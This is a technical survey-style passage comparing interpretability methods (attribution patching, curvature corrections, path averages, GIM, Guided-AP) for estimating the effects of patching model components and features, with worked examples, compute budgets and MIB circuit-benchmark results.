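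A low reliability score can also be misleading. Suppose a score advantage a falls from 0 to −6. The slope at a = 0 is 0.25, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 1.5 in the attention weight, while the true fall is 0.498. The curve has an inflection point at a = 0, so its second derivative there is zero, and so is the reliability score, even though the estimate is three times the true size. The score is also zero on both sides of a ReLU's threshold.

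### One correction in the running example

In the running example, a falls from 6 to −2. The slope at the clean end is 0.00247 and the second derivative is −0.00245. The gradient estimate is −0.020. Adding the quadratic term, ½ × 64 × (−0.00245) = −0.079, gives a corrected estimate of −0.098, but the true change is −0.878.

Both derivatives come from the flat part of the curve. Adding higher derivatives would not fix this, because the Taylor series of the sigmoid around a = 6 converges only within a distance of about 6.8, and the patch moves a by 8.

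The reliability score is about 4, well above the threshold of 0.3, so it correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy. But it doesn't show how much the feature matters. For a saturated attention weight, the score is roughly half the change in a, whether or not the path reaches the steep part of the curve. Lowering a from 14 to 6 also gives a score of about 4, although the weight falls by only 0.0025.

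Several steps do much better because some of them start on the steep part:

| Correction steps | Backward passes | Multi-step estimate | Midpoint path average with as many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.098 | −1.071 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.089 | −0.890 |
| 4 | 8 | −0.949 | −0.882 |
| 8 | 16 | −0.894 | −0.879 |

The error is about 8% with four steps and about 2% with eight, roughly consistent with the 1/K² bound. The bound is loose. The third derivative of the sigmoid is at most 0.125 in size, so the bound for four steps is 0.67, while the actual error is 0.07. With the same number of backward passes, the midpoint average is closer to the true change in every row.

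### Does most of the error come from later layers?

Zhang and Wang conclude that the dominant error comes from the network after the patched component, so corrections for the nearest nonlinearity are incomplete. This must be true for attention head outputs, as explained earlier, but their evidence supports the opposite conclusion for neurons patched before the activation function.

In one argument, they added a local correction, ½f″(z)δ², to the estimate and got errors above 750%. Here f is the neuron's activation function, z is its input, and δ is the change in z. But this term is a change in the neuron's activation, not in the target. It has to be multiplied by the target's slope with respect to that activation, a factor also missing from their comparison of curvatures. If curvature changes the activation by 0.8 and the target changes by 0.01 per unit of activation, the right correction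 is 0.008, so adding 0.8 makes the correction a hundred times too large.

A better test comes from their measurements in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, the last of its 24 layers. Only the final normalisation and a linear map separate these neurons from the logits. If later layers caused most of the error, estimates here should have been much more accurate than elsewhere. But for 128 neurons patched before the activation function, the error was 33.3% with a single logit as the target, compared with 35.2% for neurons across the model. The error was 40.9% with the log probability as the target, which adds the final softmax.

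The activation function can therefore produce an error of the usual size almost by itself, which is consistent with the much smaller errors for neurons patched after it. Kramár and colleagues chose the point after the activation function because the exact effect is the same at both points, but the rest of the computation is more linear from the later one. Using the later point also takes less compute than a curvature correction and is more accurate. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.3% for the ordinary gradient after the activation function and 11.7% for the corrected gradient before it.

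The QK fix follows the same principle by recomputing the softmax for the complete change, which accounts for every order of the softmax's Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang nevertheless group it with methods that use local curvature. In the running example, the QK fix gives −0.878 for the attention weight, while a curvature correction gives −0.098.

Their objection does apply to what follows the softmax, where the QK fix still uses a single gradient. The two corrections can be combined by recomputing the attention weights exactly and then adding the curvature with respect to those weights:

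estimated effect = g · Δw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

Here Δw is the exact change in the weights, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the target with respect to the weights. Suppose the target is the square of one weight w, and w falls from 0.998 to 0.119 as before.

| Method | Estimated change in w² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient through the score | −0.039 |
| Gradient and curvature through the score | −0.196 |
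| QK fix | −1.752 |
| QK fix and curvature with respect to the weight | −0.981 |
| True change | −0.981 |

The QK fix alone overestimates the effect because the target is curved, and the curvature correction alone misses most of the effect because the softmax is saturated. Combining the two is exact here only because the target is quadratic in w. In a real model, a later softmax could also be saturated, and a second-order correction would fail there for the same reason.

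### One Hessian-vector product for many components

A gradient estimates the effects of all components in a single backward pass, but a Hessian-vector product does not separate them so easily. Zhang and Wang suggest computing Hδ once for the changes in all components together and taking each component's part of the result. The correction for component i is then

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Only the first term belongs to the effect of changing component i alone. The sum adds half of its interaction with every other component.

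In the earlier example with a product of 2 and 3, the gradient estimate for setting either activation to zero is −6, which is exact. The shared correction adds 3 to each estimate, making both −3. The corrected estimates add up to the joint effect of −6, but each is now half the true single effect. A shared path and the halving rule produce the same error.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the components random signs, so that the interactions average out over many Hessian-vector products, though they still add noise. In Qwen3-8B, on prompts about names, they compared the combined size of a head's interactions with its own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 among 32 heads to 77.2 among all 1,152. Dictionary features in the same place also interact, so a shared correction could make single-feature estimates worse even if it improves the estimate for the whole activation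 vector.

Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component avoids the interactions, but an exact intervention is usually better. It takes one forward pass instead of two backward passes, has no approximation error, and measures the effects on all downstream features at once instead of on only one target.

Zhang and Wang consider separate path averages infeasible at the size of Llama-3.1-8B because ten points for each of 1,024 heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task. That is 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. The comparison with path averages leaves out the alternative of measuring all the effects exactly, which takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

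Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on Gemma-2-9B. The table gives results for all 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer, averaged over three layers and 30 groups of prompts about names. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects. The curvature corrections and path averages cover the 256 neurons with the largest gradient estimates and leave the other estimates unchanged.

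| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One curvature correction | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Path average, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact intervention on every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact interventions on all 14,336. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact checks, partly because the exact checks ran in batches of 16 and the Hessian-vector products ran one at a time.

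### Exact checks for missed effects

Checking only the largest estimates can miss a feature with a small estimate and a large effect. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical test for such misses:

1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, which exact checks can cover.
2. Choose random subsets of the others and patch each subset in one forward pass.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
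4. Use the variation between subsets to calculate an upper limit on the size of any missed effect, at a chosen confidence level.

If subsets containing a feature lower the target by 1.3 on average, and subsets without it lower the target by 0.5, the feature's estimated effect is −0.8. Every forward pass provides evidence about all the components, so a large missed effect can show up long before anyone has checked each component separately.

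The method assumes that effects roughly add up, and redundancy violates this assumption. If either of two features can replace the other, suppressing one matters only in subsets that also suppress the other. Kramár and colleagues show that under a simple model of interactions, the bias is proportional to the probability of including a component, so smaller subsets reduce it. But smaller subsets also make the test less efficient, because each component appears in fewer of them.

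### Correcting unmeasured effects on one prompt

Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses exact measurements to correct other estimates as well. It relies on their finding that the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. With a budget of 256 exact measurements per layer, the method works as follows:

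1. Compute gradient estimates for all neurons and sort them by size into eight equal groups.
2. Measure the exact effects of eight randomly chosen neurons from each group, 64 in total.
3. Subtract each of these neurons' estimates from its exact effect, and take the median of the differences.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Keep the exact values for the measured neurons and add the median to every other estimate.

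The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and −0.60, their median is −0.02 but their mean is −0.136, and correcting by the mean would make most of the estimates worse.

On Gemma-2-9B, with 100 groups of prompts per task, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17.4% for names, 26.2% for facts and 19.9% for subject–verb agreement, compared with spending the same running time on exact checks of the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14% and 18%.

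The median error needs to come from a random sample of estimates. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and almost doubled the error on Gemma-2-9B's name prompts.

Some of the shared error probably comes from rounding. Every exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same clean score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the measured effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues compared the same estimates with reference effects computed with a higher-precision final readout, the reductions on Gemma-2-9B were 10.1%, 23.4% and 15.4%. Most of the improvement remained, but the name task lost a large part of its improvement.

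The gains are also of limited use for finding circuits. Both Guided-AP and the exact checks already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured component doesn't change how those estimates rank by signed value, and it can't fix one that is far too small. If the median error in the running example were −0.001, the feature's estimate would change from −0.020 to −0.021, while its true effect is −0.878. The random sample of 64 from 14,336 components would include this one less than 0.5% of the time.

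### Correcting average effects over many prompts

Another version of Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component and suits studies that need average effects over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts, calculated each measured head's mean error, and added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 other groups.

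On factual prompts, this correction reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads. Across all models and tasks, using the same measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 5.8 to 14.9 times more error than the corrected estimates, so the errors evidently transferred better to new prompts than the effects did.

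On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably because the exact measurements covered the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt and so didn't represent a head's typical errors. Suppose a head's estimate is too large by 0.4 on a tenth of the prompts and correct on the rest. Its average error is 0.04. But if the researcher measures the head only when its estimate is large, the correction subtracts 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.36 in the other direction. A correction improves an average only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the error.

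Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that the calibration becomes worthwhile after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same compute for exact checks was better in every setting.

They leave sparse features to future work, and sparsity creates difficulties for both versions. With a patch value of zero, an inactive feature has an exact effect of zero, so a shared shift would add an error to a correct estimate unless the researcher excluded inactive features. The version for many prompts needs repeated measurements of the same component, but a rare feature may not be active in any of the 50 calibration groups.

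## What each method costs and how accurate it is

For one short prompt, the methods described so far take from three to more than a million passes through the model. They also estimate different quantities, so the slowest method isn't necessarily the most accurate for a given purpose. The table counts the passes for one pair of prompts. "Layers" means the places where a researcher has split the activations into features. Each point on a path takes one forward and one backward pass. A dash in the last column means that studies have tested the method only on heads, neurons, edges or input tokens.

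| Method | Passes for all features | What it estimates | Known failure | Tests on dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 forward per feature | Single effects | Misses interactions | Serves as the reference |
| Attribution patching | 3 | Single effects of small changes | Saturation, thresholds, cancellation | Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small |
| QK fix | 3, plus less than 2 forward for whole queries and keys | Single effects through attention scores | Curvature after the softmax | – |
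| GradDrop | 3, plus 1 backward per layer | A ranking less prone to cancellation | No sign or effect size | – |
| Path average, one feature at a time | Points × features | Single effects | Slower than exact patching | – |
| Path average, one layer at a time | Points × layers | Shares of a layer's joint effect | Wrong single effects when features interact | Pythia-70M |
| Path average over blended inputs (EAP-IG) | Points | Importance while the whole model changes | No fixed relation to single effects | – |
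| GIM | 3 | Effects of joint changes | Poor single effects | – |
| RelP | 3 | Effect of removing a whole activation | Small changes, saturated softmaxes | Circuits only |
| Graph with frozen attention | 1 forward, plus 1 backward per downstream feature | Direct edges in the frozen model | Misses changes in where heads attend | Rankings and directions of change, with attention frozen |
| Curvature correction | 2 backward per step and feature | Single effects of moderate changes | Overshoots, and slower than exact patching | Two layers of GPT-2 small |
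| Guided-AP | 3, plus exact checks (256 per layer in the tests) | Single effects | Large isolated errors | – |

### A budget for one prompt

A 26-layer model with one dictionary per layer and 100 active features per token in each layer has 26 × 64 × 100 = 166,400 active features on a 64-token prompt.

Exact patching takes 166,400 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Ten-point averaging, one layer at a time, takes 26 × 10 = 260 pairs of forward and backward passes. Averaging along a separate path for each feature would take 1,664,000 pairs.

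If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as in Nanda's estimate, the totals are equivalent to 4 forward passes for attribution patching, 780 for layer-by-layer averaging and 166,400 for exact patching. A patched run only needs to recompute the layers after the change, which roughly halves the last two totals but doesn't change their ratio. With three dictionaries per layer, as in the Pythia-70M experiments, the last two totals would triple.

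Exact patching of every active feature can be practical for a short prompt, because relatively few features are active. This prompt has 166,400 active features. A 26-layer model such as Gemma-2 2B, with 9,216 neurons in each MLP layer, has about 15 million neuron activations on the same prompt, 92 times as many. Kramár and colleagues point out that this kind of sparsity keeps slower methods practical at larger scales. In the timings for Gemma-2-9B, exact interventions on 14,336 neurons took about 125 seconds. At a similar speed, patching the 166,400 features would take about 24 minutes for one prompt pair and 40 hours for 100 pairs. Gradients are therefore most useful when the researcher wants averages over many prompts or has a much longer prompt.

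### Edges into 50 chosen features

Suppose a researcher wants to know how each of the 160,000 features in the earlier layers affects 50 chosen active features in the last layer. Each target needs its own backward pass, so there are 50 passes. Path averaging multiplies that number by the number of points on the path, and also by the number of upstream layers if it goes layer by layer. These counts exclude the two ordinary runs that supply the clean and patch values.

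| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient per target | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Ten blends of the input | 10 | 500 | 1,010 |
| Ten points, one layer at a time | 250 | 12,500 | 25,250 |
| Exact patching | 160,000 | 0 | 160,000 |

Exact patching doesn't get slower with more targets, because each run measures the effect on all of them. For a single upstream layer with 6,400 active features and 50 targets, layer-by-layer averaging needs 10 forward and 500 backward passes, which makes it only six times faster than exact patching. With more than about 320 targets, it is slower. Even a method that takes one gradient per target is no faster than exact patching once there are 3,200 targets, half of the active features in the next layer. It is therefore quicker to measure all the effects between two neighbouring layers than to estimate them.

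### Checking the highest estimates and bounding the rest

The estimates mainly serve to choose which components to test exactly, so Kramár and colleagues judge a method by the total compute it takes to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. Testing a component that has a large estimate but no real effect wastes one forward pass, whereas underestimating an important component can waste thousands. If nine of the ten most important components are at the top of the estimated ranking but the tenth is in 5,000th place, a researcher working down the ranking has to test 5,000 components to find all ten.

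By this measure, attribution patching did better than every gradient-free alternative tested, including testing components in random order and patching them in blocks. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text than when they were carefully matched. Its misses mattered much less when the goal was to find only 90% of the important components in Pythia-12B, because it missed only a small minority of them.

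To bound the effects that these checks miss, Kramár and colleagues use the random subsets described earlier. For each unchecked component, they test the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ in size, with the statistic

t = (θ − |d|) / s

where d is the component's effect as estimated from the subsets, and s is the standard error of that estimate. Suppose d = 0.02 and s = 0.01. For θ = 0.05, t is 3, and if the true effect were that large, a result this low would occur only about 0.1% of the time. At 99% confidence, the limit for this component is about 0.043.

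To rule out any missed effect of size θ, the test has to reject the hypothesis of such an effect for every unchecked component, so the least certain component determines the overall bound. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of subsets, so halving it takes four times as many forward passes.

In experiments on attention vectors and neurons, Kramár and colleagues applied the test to the components that remained after they set aside the 1,024 highest-ranked. In one case the bound settled fairly early at the largest effect the ranking had missed. In another, with no large miss, it kept tightening as they added subsets. With many prompt pairs, each subset can use a randomly chosen pair, so the test takes far less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair. In the budget above, checking 1,000 features and running 2,000 random subsets would take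 about 3,000 forward passes, less than 2% of an exhaustive test. Interactions between features could still bias the bound.

### The MIB benchmark

The circuit track of the MIB benchmark measures whether the selected parts together reproduce the model's behaviour, which tests of single effects don't show. It uses four kinds of task: completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

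Mueller and colleagues rank a model's edges with the method under test, keep the best ones, and give all the others their values from a contrasting prompt. They then compute

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the contrasting prompt's answer. A circuit with f = 0 recovers none of the difference, and one with f = 1 matches the full model. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the results in two scores. With k as the fraction of edges kept,

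CPR = ∫₀¹ f dk  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the full model, so zero is best. Leaving out edges that work against the right answer can push f above 1, which raises the CPR but worsens the CMD.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. With the ten sizes and the trapezoidal rule that Mueller and colleagues use, the circuit with half of all edges gets 40% of the weight, and those with 5% or fewer get about 7% combined. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, a circuit with half of them is far too big for anyone to interpret.

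Edin and colleagues compared methods on 11 combinations of model and task. The average CPR was 0.93 for attribution patching on edges, 1.30 for layer-by-layer path averages, 1.56 for blended inputs and 2.13 for GIM, compared with 0.27 for random scores. The full model always has f = 1 and makes up a quarter of the weight in CPR, so GIM's average implies that f averaged about 2.5 at the other sizes, meaning that these circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. On CMD, GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does better on CPR because it separates helpful edges from harmful ones, since the CMD ranking ignores signs.

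Zhang and Wang tested their five-step curvature correction in six of these settings. The next table gives the resulting CPRs, with GIM's scores from Edin and colleagues in the last column. The papers' scores for the two baselines differ by less than 0.1, except for attribution patching on the science questions, where Edin and colleagues report 1.08.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | EAP-IG, blended inputs | Five-step correction | GIM |
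|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, names | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

The correction beat attribution patching and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five settings. On the name task with Gemma-2 2B, its CPR was far below EAP-IG's, and its CMD was slightly worse than either baseline's. It had these weaker results even though, for single attention heads in the same model and task, it reduced attribution patching's error from 16.5% to 6.6%.

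The correction also takes much more compute than GIM. Zhang and Wang report that it scores GPT-2 small's edges on 100 examples in 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for attribution patching. But running five separate steps for each edge would take more than 32 million backward passes, so the 4.5 seconds must be for a version that shares passes between edges. The circuit scores, however, come from correcting each edge separately. For the quick methods, scoring takes a small part of the total time, because testing the circuits at all the sizes adds 12 to 24 minutes.

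Exact measurements don't guarantee the best circuit either. Exact edge patching had the highest CPR on the names task in GPT-2 small (2.30), but it reached only 1.21 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues say this may be because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow, and because it tests each edge alone. The smaller number of examples may account for much of the gap, because the five-step correction also estimates the effect of each edge alone, and it scored 1.76 on the same task and model.

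All these circuits consist of edges between attention heads and MLP layers. Another track of the benchmark includes SAE features, but it tests whether they isolate a concept, not whether a method estimates their effects correctly.

### Why GIM wins on circuits and loses on single effects

Zhang and Wang also tested GIM on the effects of single attention heads, and it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For the five most important heads, GIM's error on the name task was 54.7% in GPT-2 small and 30.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 18.1% and 19.8% for attribution patching. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching identified 46% of the five most important heads on average, and GIM identified 24%. The exception was the task of choosing a later year in GPT-2 small, where GIM had a lower error but still found fewer of the most important heads.

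A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, either one is enough to add 2 points of logit difference, and edge C independently adds 0.3. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so each has a single effect of 0, while removing C lowers the logit difference by 0.3. A perfect ranking of single effects therefore puts C first, and a circuit with only C recovers 0.3 of the 2.3 points, or 13%. A method that divides the joint effect equally gives A and B a score of 1 each. Its one-edge circuit recovers 2 of the 2.3 points, or 87%, even though both scores are wrong as estimates of single effects.

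GIM's changes to the backward pass, such as halving the gradient at products, are meant for this second kind of score. The comparison is imperfect because the circuit benchmark scores edges and the other test scores whole heads. The result also depends on how the errors are averaged. In a separate test with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower typical error than attribution patching, 2.6% versus 4.4% for heads and 31.4% versus 35.2% for neurons patched before the activation function. GIM may improve many small estimates while distorting the largest.

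A researcher who wants to predict what happens when one feature changes should use attribution patching and check the important cases exactly. For finding a circuit that works when everything else is replaced, GIM or EAP-IG is a better starting point, but a diagram shouldn't present the resulting scores as the effects of individual edges. It is still unknown whether GIM would have the same advantage for circuits of dictionary features.

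### Can a circuit score prefer the wrong circuit?

A high circuit score is imperfect evidence. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with equal numbers of components. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's, then counted how often its answers matched the model's on new prompts. For circuits found by attribution patching, EAP-IG and two other methods, the circuit with the better KL score matched the model's answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

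Some disagreement is inevitable because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close decision, while a large change elsewhere may leave the answer the same. The loss in matched answers was also modest when Geng and colleagues made the circuits by editing known ones and replaced the excluded parts with values from other prompts. On four language-model tasks, the score was wrong for 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, and the circuit with the better score matched 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points fewer answers on average. When they replaced the excluded parts with zeros, the error rate on the task of choosing a later year rose to 53.4%, and the average loss rose to 25.5 points.

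They argue that replacing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining parts unfamiliar inputs, and that the score partly reflects how well the circuit handles those inputs. In 100 selected cases where the score was persistently higher for the wrong circuit, restoring some of the model's original signals reversed the ranking 96 times. However, the count of matching answers also comes from circuits whose surroundings were replaced, so it doesn't independently measure how the intact model works.

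### Stability across prompts and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit when the data changes. They resampled each dataset 100 times, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each resample. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799.

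Part of this variation is real, because the exact effect of an edge also varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was about half its mean, while the standard deviation of the attribution patching estimate often exceeded its mean. In those cases, a researcher using attribution patching would need at least four times as many prompts to estimate the average with the same relative precision. More prompts reduce this noise, but they don't correct an estimate that is consistently too small because of saturation.

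Changing the settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG for the task of choosing a later year gave circuits that shared only three edges, for an index of 0.086. One circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index couldn't have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller. On the name task, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model's answer on at least 69% of inputs, so it is not surprising that they also differed from each other.

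Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This check can take little extra compute if a researcher stores each prompt's edge scores, because each resample then requires only averaging them again and selecting a new circuit, with no further passes through the model. The same procedure would work for dictionary features, but the published figures are for edges between whole components.

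The choice of contrasting prompts is another source of variation, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to remove it. Their spectral circuit analysis takes gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, not its activations:

1. Write 100 examples of the task, each in five paraphrases, and average the gradients over the paraphrases of each example.
2. For the attention heads of each layer, and separately for its MLP matrices, use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these gradients.
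3. Score each head or matrix by its share of these directions per weight, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

This takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, compared with 200 forward and 100 backward for attribution patching on 100 prompt pairs. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its rankings of attention heads were at least about as good as those of attribution patching and EAP-IG. For the name task in GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients worked much worse, so the improvement comes from the shared directions.

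The scores have no sign and don't predict the result of any particular intervention, so they can replace a ranking but not an effect estimate. The method also requires units that have their own weights in the model. A dictionary feature is a direction in the activations and has no weights of its own there, so the published version can't score it.
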